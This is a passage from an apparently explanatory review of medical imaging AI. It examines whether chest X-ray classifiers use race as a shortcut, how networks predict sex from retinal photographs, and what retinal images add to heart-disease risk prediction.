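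Matching did not remove the gap for fluid around the lungs. At Stanford, the model found the fluid in 71% of the Black patients' images that showed it and 77% of the White patients'. After resampling, the figures were 72% and 78%. Boston had a similar gap. The differences were much the same when models were trained at one hospital and tested at the other, which Glocker and colleagues take as a sign that the test sets cause them. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, but caution that their methods could miss a weak connection.

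Black patients also had fewer false alarms for fluid, so the model seems to have given them lower scores whether or not they had fluid. A shift like this can change who gets missed without changing the AUC within either group. Suppose healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients' scores follow the same curve with an average of 2. A threshold of 1 flags 84% of the sick and 16% of the healthy. If every score in a second group is 0.3 lower, the same threshold flags only 76% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups.

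Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers. They analysed Boston and Stanford separately, and no classifier had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. False-alarm rates did differ significantly, in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, by medians of 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. The pattern persisted when they trained backbones on racially balanced data, and even when they used a backbone with random weights. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on a backbone having learned to recognise race, although random features carry some information about race.

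Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that small groups provide too little data to set a threshold, and that self-reported race has unclear boundaries. Thresholds can also be set by something other than race. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, William Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by using separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

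### Changing how strongly a model encodes race

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest case that encoding matters. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. Models that encoded a group more strongly tended to have more unequal rates of underdiagnosis. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models predicting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age in models predicting "no finding".

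A training setting could increase both encoding and inequality without one causing the other. But Yang and colleagues also used methods that counteract reliance on group membership. In one, a second network is trained to predict the group from the features, while the backbone is trained to make that prediction fail. On new Boston patients, such methods greatly reduced the gaps with little loss of AUC. For enlarged hearts, for example, ordinary models' miss rates differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and the methods closed this gap.

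The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five outside collections and examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and group. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. Overall accuracy transferred much better. One model trained at Stanford had almost the same rate of false "no finding" labels for women and men there, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

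Models chosen for encoding the least group information had smaller gaps at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. This supports removing group information when a model will be used elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for race, because only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, included it.

Brown and colleagues tested race more directly by training models to detect enlarged hearts on Stanford X-rays, with an extra output for race. During training, they used this output to make the backbone encode race more or less strongly, trying 25 settings with five runs each. The models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal errors for Black and White patients (a rank correlation of 0.47). Some models with more equal errors were as accurate as the original, so the original's reliance on race did not improve its accuracy. Among these studies, this is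 the best evidence of a diagnostic X-ray model using race as a shortcut.

In their skin-disease model, by contrast, changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on its tendency to miss acne more often in older people. This tendency had looked like a clear case of a shortcut because the model encoded age and patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different or being labeled less accurately in older patients.

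In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the conditions for a shortcut in brain scans. They first confirmed that networks could predict sex and race from MRI scans. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on sets in which most patients with the disease were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other, and tested them on sets with the opposite pattern. Performance clearly dropped. It dropped less when they repeated the experiment with race, but they could not make that imbalance as strong because the collection included only 85 Black people.

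They also compared saliency maps. The brain regions that gained importance in the sex-biased models largely matched those that networks used to predict sex, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. For race, the correlations were 0.32 with one type of network and 0.08 with the other. The experiment shows that a diagnostic model will use sex when sex helps predict the diagnosis in its training data, with weaker evidence for race. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary training data.

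### Removing race from the features

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that had not been trained on any of the Boston X-rays, and left the models' backbones unchanged. For each patient characteristic, they subtracted the part of every feature that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then trained new classifiers for ten X-ray findings on what remained and measured how much the AUC fell.

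| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Average fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex and race could be predicted from the features better than heart failure could, but removing information about heart failure reduced diagnostic performance at least twelve times as much as removing information about sex or race. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the findings accounted for about half of the variation in these reductions. The larger effect for heart failure makes medical sense, since it often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the chest.

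The result is good evidence that these models could work without a simple race signal, but weaker evidence that they did not use one. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could compensate by relying more on other features correlated with race. A more flexible network could still predict race from the altered features with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a non-linear removal method on five characteristics, sex and race again mattered least.

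The AUC is also a poor way to detect this harm. In the bell-curve example, the model misses 24% of the sick in one group and 16% in the other. The AUC is 0.921 within each group, and if the groups are equal in size and equally often sick, the shift that causes this gap lowers the combined AUC only to 0.919. A change of 0.0015 could therefore accompany a substantial difference in missed cases.

Kim and colleagues also compared four racial groups and measured the difference between the highest and lowest AUC. Removing race information reduced this difference only from 0.071 to 0.070. They attribute the difference mainly to how diseases appear in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups.

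Sutariya and Petersen removed parts of the image instead. They trained disease models on one frontal X-ray per Boston patient, using whole images, images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, or images with everything blacked out except the lungs and a margin around them. They then tested whether race could be predicted from the models' features, using X-rays from Boston and Stanford.

| Images | AUC for race, Boston | AUC for race, Stanford | AUC for disease, Stanford | Difference in disease AUC between racial groups, Stanford |
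|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a rectangle | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out beyond the lungs | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

The experiment only partly supports their conclusion that cropping can reduce racial shortcut learning while keeping the diagnosis accurate. Cropping did not reduce the AUC for race on the Boston images. It did on the Stanford images, but they used those only for testing, so the drop may mean that the race cue learned in Boston transferred less well, not that the features contained less information about race. Blacking out the surroundings lowered the AUC for race the most but did not make diagnosis more equal. Cropping is worth trying because it takes little effort and did little harm, but these results don't show that the original model used race.

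### Diagnosis without the lungs

A disease model can also rely on the wrong part of an image when race is not involved. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect five conditions on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. With a rectangle over the lungs blacked out, the AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with only the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs.

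A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs hidden found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. Some of the networks' success may still have a medical basis, because the heart and some of the fluid around the lungs can remain visible. But when detecting enlarged hearts, a network gave weight to pacemakers, which are more common in patients with the condition but don't cause it.

On X-rays from the NIH, the networks trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. Sourget and colleagues had expected this drop, since shortcuts often work only in one collection. But they tested the networks on whole images, which the networks had not seen in training, and this may also explain the drop. Race is easier to predict from outside the lungs than from the lungs alone, so a network that relies on the outside regions could use race, but Sourget and colleagues did not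 test whether theirs did.

### When group membership is evidence

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that a good model may have to encode group membership. If a disease is more common in one group, even a perfect model's diagnoses reveal something about who belongs to that group. Removing every trace of group membership would force the model to make mistakes.

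Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, and a model must label the same share of each group as sick. If that share is 20%, the model will miss at least a third of the sick patients in the first group and wrongly label as sick at least one in nine of the healthy patients in the second. Whatever the share, the two groups' overall error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points.

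However, a model can miss disease in the group it has learned to treat as healthy. Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. A patient with the shadow has a 50% chance of disease if they are from group A and a 17% chance if they are from group B. If the hospital follows up every patient with a chance above 30%, it will investigate the patient from group A and send the one from group B home, although their X-rays show the same shadow.

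If the 20% and 5% are accurate, so are the two chances, and the dispute is about whether the hospital should act on them. But the 5% may be wrong. The labels in the Boston and Stanford collections come from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that doctors already underdiagnose some groups. If radiologists missed disease in group B, the model would learn that group B is healthier than it is. The 5% may also be accurate at one hospital and wrong at another. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that such effects can vary by place and over time.

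Researchers can tell these cases apart by varying how strongly a model encodes race, as Brown and colleagues did, and testing it at several hospitals. If weaker encoding makes diagnosis less accurate at every hospital, race or something closely tied to it carries real diagnostic information, but if it only makes errors more equal across racial groups, the model was using a shortcut. Researchers could also give the model direct measurements of likely causes, such as kidney disease or smoking. If race then doesn't improve diagnosis further, the model can use those measurements instead.

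Another approach uses counterfactual images. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to change the race or sex signal in an X-ray while keeping everything else the same, then checked whether the diagnosis changed. The test flagged about 96% of strongly biased models, but also about 15% of the least biased ones. It can provide evidence that a diagnostic model uses the signal, but not that the use is justified. It also depends on the generator leaving signs of disease untouched, which is hard to verify when nobody can see the race signal. Petersen and colleagues raise a deeper problem with sex. Because sex affects the body in many ways, it is unclear which of those effects a counterfactual image should change.

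None of these tests can correct a wrong label. To do that, researchers would need diagnoses that do not depend on the original X-ray report, such as those from CT scans or later medical records, for both the patients the model labeled healthy and those it labeled sick. They could then check whether the disease is really rarer in one group and count the sick patients the model missed in each group.

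## Sex from photographs of the retina

Sex is a simpler case than race. Hospitals record it fairly consistently, men and women attend the same clinics in similar numbers, and other measurements show that their eyes differ slightly. Eye doctors look for disease in fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the retina. But before Poplin and colleagues published their study, which was mainly about heart disease risk, eye doctors knew of no difference between the sexes that they could see in these photographs.

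The training photographs came from two collections. The 48,101 patients from UK Biobank were about 90% White, and all were photographed with the same model of camera. The 236,234 patients from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, were mostly Hispanic, and their clinics used several makes of camera. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 on new patients from each collection (12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS).

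Neither test counts as external validation, because both collections also supplied training data. But unlike the network in the two-hospital example, this one could not have reached an AUC of 0.97 just by recognising the clinic, since that would require the clinics to be almost completely segregated by sex.

### Other hospitals, diseased eyes and poor photographs

Korot and colleagues, who are doctors, built their network without writing code, using a Google tool that automates the design. They trained it on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs and tested it on later ones from the same collection, where its AUC was 0.93 and its accuracy 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which were taken with a different camera from the same manufacturer.

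Most of the fall in accuracy came from patients with disease at the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 photographs without foveal disease and 69.4% of the 108 with it. In eyes without the disease, like those it had trained on, it did almost as well at the second hospital as in UK Biobank, which suggests it wasn't relying on a cue specific to one collection. Some patients could be in both sets, since both are British and neither contains names.

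Korot and colleagues take the gap in accuracy between healthy and diseased eyes as a sign that the fovea matters for predicting sex. They may be right, but eyes with disease at the fovea often have disease elsewhere in the retina. UK Biobank participants were also mostly healthy, so the network may have been trained on too few damaged retinas to predict sex well from them.

The network also did surprisingly well on bad photographs. It predicted sex correctly for 77.0% of the 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside because they could not see the main structures of the retina clearly enough. Much of the information the network uses therefore remains even when those structures are unclear to a specialist.

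*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in Singapore that used 172,170 retinal photographs of Malay, Indian and Chinese adults to predict sex. The AUC was 0.87 per photograph and 0.94 per person. The AUC per person was 0.96 below the age of 65 and 0.90 above it. The difference between men's and women's retinas may shrink with age, but the lower AUC could also be due to cataracts, which become more common with age and blur the photographs.

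Networks trained on far fewer photographs do much worse. In *Learning from small data*, Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) reached at most 0.72 after training on about 1,700 photographs, roughly a thousandth as many as Poplin and colleagues used.

### Measuring the retina by hand

In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues tried to predict sex from retinal photographs without a neural network. As they recount in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), they photographed the eyes of 112 young adults and took about 40 measurements of each, including the angles of the main blood vessels, the colour of the retina, and the shape of the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A regression that combined the measurements had an AUC of 0.779. Some later papers report this figure as an accuracy of 77.9%, which is a different measure and harder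 to achieve.

Women tended to have a more oval optic disc, more green and blue in the retina, and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea. The team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so one would expect about two to look significant by chance. This weakens the evidence for any single difference but matters much less for the combined score, because the regression that predicted each person's sex was fitted only to the other people.

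The combined score also worked in a larger group. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, report 80.4% for adults over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima. They took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 eyes.

The letter *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) replied to the first of these studies. Dieck and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy of each photograph from the original, which evens out broad differences in colour. Their network still predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy in UK Biobank, so it can't have needed those differences.

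The letter also describes a test of one biological explanation. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a faint patchwork in the light-sensing cells. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have labeled their photographs male, but it labeled 33 of the 36 female.

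That rules out the patchwork as the main cue, but the networks could still be detecting traces of mascara, as eye doctors half-seriously suggested to Dieck and colleagues. People with Turner syndrome generally live as women and may wear it too. A better test would use people whose recorded sex and sex chromosomes differ. Korot and colleagues had a photograph of one such person in their test set, and their network's prediction matched the chromosomes, but a single case is very weak evidence, and the mismatch could be a clerical error.

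To look for a visible cue, Dieck and colleagues marked the optic disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs. Their sizes and positions overlapped too much between men and women to be useful. The researchers then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, and noticed the vessels around the disc. The angle between these vessels did correlate with sex, so they reached one of Yamashita's features by a different method.

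### Where the networks look

Heatmaps are popular but have been of limited help. Poplin and colleagues asked three ophthalmologists to examine 100 maps for each trait without telling them which trait it was. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, vessels in 71% and nothing specific in 50%. But the maps came from separate networks that were smaller and less powerful than the one with the AUC of 0.97, so they may not show what that network used.

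Dieck and colleagues used a more direct method. They covered one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. The area around the disc strongly affected the score in 80% of 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula, the region around the fovea, did so in about half.

A third approach builds the explanation into the network. BagNet scores small patches of an image separately and then averages the scores, so anyone can see how much each patch contributed. In a 2021 study by Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues, patches at the optic disc gave most of the evidence for "male" and patches at the macula gave most of the evidence for "female". Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues write in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that the study could not identify which features in those patches were responsible. BagNet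 can't compare vessels on opposite sides of the photograph, so wide vessel angles are unlikely to be the only clue to sex in the photographs.

The methods broadly agree in highlighting the disc, the vessels and the macula, but these are the main landmarks in any photograph of a healthy retina, so a heatmap has few other features to highlight. A heatmap that highlights the disc also doesn't show whether the model uses the disc's colour, its outline or the vessels crossing it.

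Betzler and colleagues tested the networks on 649 photographs that happened to miss the optic disc altogether. The AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 to 0.85 for all photographs of the outer retina. They conclude that the disc is the main structure the networks use. The lower AUC is consistent with this, but 0.69 is still well above chance, so some of the information lies elsewhere. A network trained only on photographs without the disc might find more of that information.

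### From heatmaps to five differences

Delavari and colleagues used heatmaps to form guesses, then tested those guesses on new patients. Their preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes the procedure most fully.

They first assembled 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, some from a public collection and some from Vancouver General Hospital, and trained networks on about 70% of them. The network they chose to interpret had an AUC of 0.66 on the public photographs and 0.73 on those from Vancouver. A more complex network did slightly better, but its visualisations were harder to understand. As a check, they trained another network on shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance.

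Next they made saliency maps, which showed that the network responded mainly to the disc and vessels. They also changed photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or for "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes, a sharper disc and a dark ring around it. The team used these pictures to write 14 hypotheses, such as that men have more vessel branches.

They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, kept nine that differed between men and women, and measured those again in another 400, where five of the differences replicated. The table gives the effect size, *d* (the gap between the men's and women's averages divided by the standard deviation), for those five and for one that did not replicate.

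| In men | *d* in 100 photographs | *d* in 400 photographs | Adjusted *p*-value in the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

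Every effect shrank in the second round, most by more than half. This is normal when researchers pick the largest differences from a small sample, because some of those differences were large partly by chance. Without the second round, the team would have reported an effect of about 1 for vessel branches and a convincing difference in disc size.

The team handled multiple tests carefully but not perfectly. It used no correction in the first round, which is fine for a shortlist. In the second, it used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. The reported *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference in only one direction. This is defensible because the hypotheses specified a direction, but the paper doesn't mention one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, the last two of the five differences would have adjusted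 *p*-values of about 0.09 and 0.10 and would not pass.

The paper's table also shows that ten features passed the first round, but the second round left out one of them, vessel cover in the macula. If the team had retested it and found no difference, the same two results would have come out just above 0.05. The differences in junctions, branches and the dark ring remain significant under either change. But the 400 photographs came from 297 patients, and treating two eyes of one person as independent makes all the *p*-values somewhat too small.

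Even a real difference in these measurements might come from the sharpness of the photographs rather than from anatomy, because software traced the vessels and can probably find more branches in a sharper photograph. This problem is less likely to affect the dark ring, which resembles the colour difference that Yamashita's team found in Japanese eyes.

The preprint also claims that the network uses the surviving differences, because the hypotheses came only from the network. That doesn't follow, because the second half of the procedure measured people's eyes without testing the network again. To show that the network uses a feature, the team would have to alter that feature and check whether the network's prediction changes, as with the ports in chest X-rays. The patients also differed in age, averaging 82 years in the Vancouver training photographs and 43 in the 400 test photographs.

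### Teaching people to see it

The published version of the study adds an experiment with 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with fundus photographs. In each of 100 trials, they saw one photograph from a man and one from a woman and had to pick the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they took the test again.

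The ophthalmologists went from 51.6% correct to 65.9%, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage before or after. The share of such pairs that someone gets right is equivalent to an AUC, so both groups reached about 0.66. The network scored the same on the public photographs and 0.73 on those from Vancouver.

This is good evidence that people can learn to see part of a cue that had been invisible to them. It is weaker evidence that the five features explain the improvement. All participants received both the presentation and practice with feedback, so they may have picked up other cues during practice. A comparison group that practised without the presentation would separate the effects of the presentation and the practice.

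Dieck and colleagues had tried something similar with an online quiz that taught people about vessel angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback and tested them on 50 more. Players averaged 54%, and the best scored around 70%. The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. If the cue follows a bell curve in each sex, 54% on single photographs corresponds to about 56% on pairs, so the Vancouver training still worked better.

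### How much the named features explain

The effect sizes make it possible to estimate how far the five features go, with the same bell-curve assumption as in the calculation for race. If the averages for men and women are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two people at once, and the difference between two independent measurements has √2 times the spread of one.

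For the strongest of the five, with *d* = 0.30, this gives an AUC of 0.58. If the five were independent of one another within each sex, their squared effects would add up, and the combined *d* would be

√(0.30² + 0.27² + 0.24² + 0.21² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.55,

which gives an AUC of 0.65. An AUC of 0.97 requires a *d* of about 2.7. The table applies the same conversion to the other results. Its last column divides the squared effect of the five features together by the squared effect that each result requires.

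| Result | AUC | Equivalent *d* | Share covered by the five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues' network, public photographs | 0.66 | 0.58 | 91% |
| The same network, Vancouver photographs | 0.73 | 0.86 | 41% |
| Yamashita and colleagues' 42 measurements, Kumejima | 0.80 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Korot and colleagues' network | 0.93 | 2.1 | 7% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 0.97 | 2.7 | 4% |

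These shares are too high, because junctions, branches and total length all describe the same tree of vessels and surely overlap. Counting them as one feature lowers the combined AUC to 0.62.

The five features could therefore account for much of what Delavari and colleagues' small network does, but hardly any of what the best networks do. Reaching 0.97 would take about 80 independent features, each as strong as the best of the five. In an account from the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health, Ipek Oruc, who led the study, accepts that more differences remain to be discovered.

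Yamashita and colleagues think the rest may consist of many small differences. Their results make this plausible, because 42 crude measurements reached 0.80 on Kumejima and a network can combine far more. But these studies don't rule out a single strong cue that nobody has thought to measure.

### Evidence from outside the photographs

Much of the score is unexplained, so the case for a real signal rests partly on measurements of the eye made with other instruments. Men's eyes are longer on average than women's (23.71 mm versus 23.28 mm on Kumejima, a *d* of about 0.5), and networks can estimate eye length from a fundus photograph. Eye length is therefore a plausible mediator, and a stronger one than any of the five features, but on its own it would give an AUC of only 0.64.

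Eye length also can't explain all of the hand measurements. Vessels tend to lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes, but women's vessels lie closer than men's even though women have shorter eyes. Dieck and colleagues say the likely reason is a difference in the shape of the eyeball.

Height would be a much stronger mediator if it could be estimated from a retinal photograph. Men on Kumejima were on average 12.6 cm taller than women, enough for height alone to predict sex with an AUC of 0.93. But within each sex, Yamashita and colleagues found no relation between height and their score for how masculine a retina looked. The score correlated only weakly with eye length, at about 0.12 in each sex. A neural network might detect something about body size that the 42 measurements miss, so these results don't rule out height as a mediator.

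Illnesses and habits that differ between men and women could also leave traces in the retina. A 2026 follow-up, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, examines this possibility with the same measurements. Smoking, at least, is too rare to explain the main result. Fewer than 10% of Poplin and colleagues' British test patients smoked, and 45% were men. Even if every smoker had been a man, a model that identified smokers perfectly but had no other information would have had an AUC of only 0.61 for predicting sex.

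Models can also predict sex from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to scan the layers of the retina in depth. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which the AUC for sex was 0.80 from fundus photographs, 0.84 from single OCT cross-sections and 0.90 from full OCT scans. The OCT results cannot be due to an artefact of colour photography.

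Yamashita and colleagues also followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren for three years, photographing them with the same model of camera each time. The AUC for predicting sex from 54 measurements was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. They attribute the rise to puberty. If they are right, the rise strongly supports a bodily cue, because there is no reason to expect a fault in how the school's photographs were taken to appear at that age.

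The samples are small, however, and the estimates vary between analyses. An earlier analysis of 119 eyes from children aged 8.5 gave 0.63, while this one gave 0.56. Only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls at age 11.5, and two or three would be expected to by chance. A larger study could test the explanation by comparing children of the same age at different stages of puberty.

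Some researchers already use sex prediction to look for differences in disease between men and women. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues selected 2,967 photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes, with the men and women similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of damage. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The saliency maps highlighted the macula in women, and the disc and outer vessels in men. The team suggests that women may be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, and men at higher risk of the abnormal vessel growth that occurs in advanced disease.

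They present this only as a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that the network treats the macula as evidence for "female" and the disc as evidence for "male" whether or not the patient has diabetes. Ilanchezian and colleagues found the same split in a study that wasn't about diabetes. The Vancouver team's earlier maps of healthy eyes did not show it, but those came from different patients and cameras. Training the same network on an equal number of healthy eyes from EyePACS would show whether the split depends on the disease, and medical records could show directly whether women get more swelling in the macula.

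## Heart disease risk from photographs of the retina

Doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease with calculators that combine facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Poplin and colleagues asked how many of these facts a retinal photograph reveals, and whether it can predict heart attacks directly.

| Prediction | Patients | From the photograph | From guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
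| Age | UK Biobank | off by 3.3 years | off by 7.1 years |
| Age | EyePACS | off by 3.4 years | off by 8.5 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | off by 11.4 mmHg | off by 14.6 mmHg |
| Diastolic blood pressure | UK Biobank | off by 6.4 mmHg | off by 7.8 mmHg |
| Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) | EyePACS | off by 1.39 points | off by 1.67 points |
| Current smoking | UK Biobank | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
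| Major cardiovascular event within five years | UK Biobank | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.50 |

For the numerical traits, "guessing" means giving every patient the average value. The age estimates are far better than that, but the blood sugar estimates are only slightly better. Predicted systolic pressure rose with the true value up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so the network underestimated the highest pressures.

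The photograph's AUC of 0.70 for cardiovascular events is close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. Combining the photograph with SCORE also gave 0.72. A model using age, sex, blood pressure, body-mass index and smoking had an AUC of 0.72 without the photograph and 0.73 with it. The study was too small to show whether the photograph adds anything, because only 105 of the roughly 12,000 test patients had an event and the margin of error on each AUC was about 0.05 either way.

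### Predicting heart attacks from age and sex

Heart attacks are more common in older people and in men. A network can infer both age and sex from a retinal photograph, so it could predict heart attacks from these alone, without detecting anything about the heart or blood vessels that a doctor doesn't already know.

In Poplin and colleagues' test set, age alone predicted events with an AUC of 0.66 and sex alone with 0.57. If age and sex are independent, the bell-curve formula from the section on sex gives an AUC of about 0.67 for the two combined, which is within the margin of error of the 0.70 from the photograph.

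Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) show in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* how misleading such a prediction can be. They trained networks on photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar to predict about 17 traits and blood measurements, including testosterone. The testosterone network explained 54% of the variation between people, but it had mostly been detecting their sex. Separate networks trained on women and on men explained only 3% and 4%. Smaller training sets did not cause the drop, because a network trained on a random half of the data still explained 48%. A simple formula using age and sex predicted testosterone better than the original network did.

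The results were stronger for blood pressure, which the network predicted better than the formula did. Networks trained on only one sex explained 44% of the variation in systolic pressure among women and 19% among men. The retina therefore seems to contain some information about blood pressure beyond age and sex. But among the 152 test patients over 50, who are most at risk of heart disease, the main network explained only 4% of the variation.

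### How to test for added value

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing what the photograph adds to the facts a doctor already has. They first fit a model that predicts events from known factors such as age, sex and blood pressure. They then fit a second model with the same factors plus the image score, and compare the two on patients whose data was not used to fit either model.

A hypothetical example shows why this comparison is necessary. In a group of 1,000 people, half are older and half are younger. Over ten years, 12% of the older people and 4% of the younger people have a heart attack, for a total of 80 heart attacks. Two image scores each flag 500 people as high-risk. Score X detects age imperfectly, while score Y detects something unrelated to age.

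| Group | Score X: people | Score X: heart attacks | Score Y: people | Score Y: heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, flagged | 400 | 48 (12%) | 250 | 39 (15.6%) |
| Older, not flagged | 100 | 12 (12%) | 250 | 21 (8.4%) |
| Younger, flagged | 100 | 4 (4%) | 250 | 13 (5.2%) |
| Younger, not flagged | 400 | 16 (4%) | 250 | 7 (2.8%) |

On their own, scores X and Y both flag 52 of the 80 people who go on to have a heart attack, and both have an AUC of 0.58. Age group alone has an AUC of 0.64. Adding score X leaves it at 0.64, because people of the same age have the same risk whether or not score X flags them. Adding score Y instead raises it to 0.68.

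A higher AUC means the model ranks patients better, but doctors also need to know whether it would change anyone's treatment. Suppose they treat everyone with a risk of at least 10%. Using age alone, they treat all 500 older people. With score Y, they stop treating the 250 older people it does not flag. This spares 229 people an unnecessary treatment, but the other 21 lose treatment and go on to have a heart attack.

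The net reclassification index (NRI) summarises such changes by adding two differences. For people who later have an event, the difference is the share who move up a risk category minus the share who move down. For everyone else, it is the share who move down minus the share who move up. Here the NRI is −21/80 + 229/920, or about −0.01, so by this measure score Y does not improve classification at this threshold.

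Many studies instead report a continuous NRI, which counts any change in predicted risk, however small. Score Y has a continuous NRI of 0.33. So the same score can look useless or impressive depending on which version a paper reports, and only the version with a threshold describes decisions a doctor would make.

Researchers also need to check calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should have an event. The AUC does not measure this. If a model halved every risk in the example, the AUC would still be 0.68, but the highest-risk group's predicted risk would be 7.8% and nobody would get treatment.

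### Results in large cohorts

*Prediction of cardiovascular markers and diseases using retinal fundus images*, a review of 24 deep-learning studies published up to 2023, found only four that compared their results with a standard risk score in patients followed over time. Three of those four reported an improvement. About a fifth of the 24 studies validated their models on external data.

The largest test used Scotland's screening programme for diabetic eye disease. *Can deep learning on retinal images augment known risk factors* (Mellor, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) included 38,730 new cases of cardiovascular disease among people with type 2 diabetes, several hundred times as many as Poplin and colleagues had.

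Two other studies used UK Biobank. Tseng, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, tested a network trained to predict calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, seen on CT scans. They added its score to QRISK3, the calculator British doctors use. Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, trained a network to predict an American Heart Association health score based on diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure. They then combined the network's prediction with the actual health score, age, sex, income and other social factors.

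The table gives C-statistics, which extend the AUC to patients followed for different lengths of time. They measure how often, in a pair of patients, the model predicts a higher risk for the one who has an event first.

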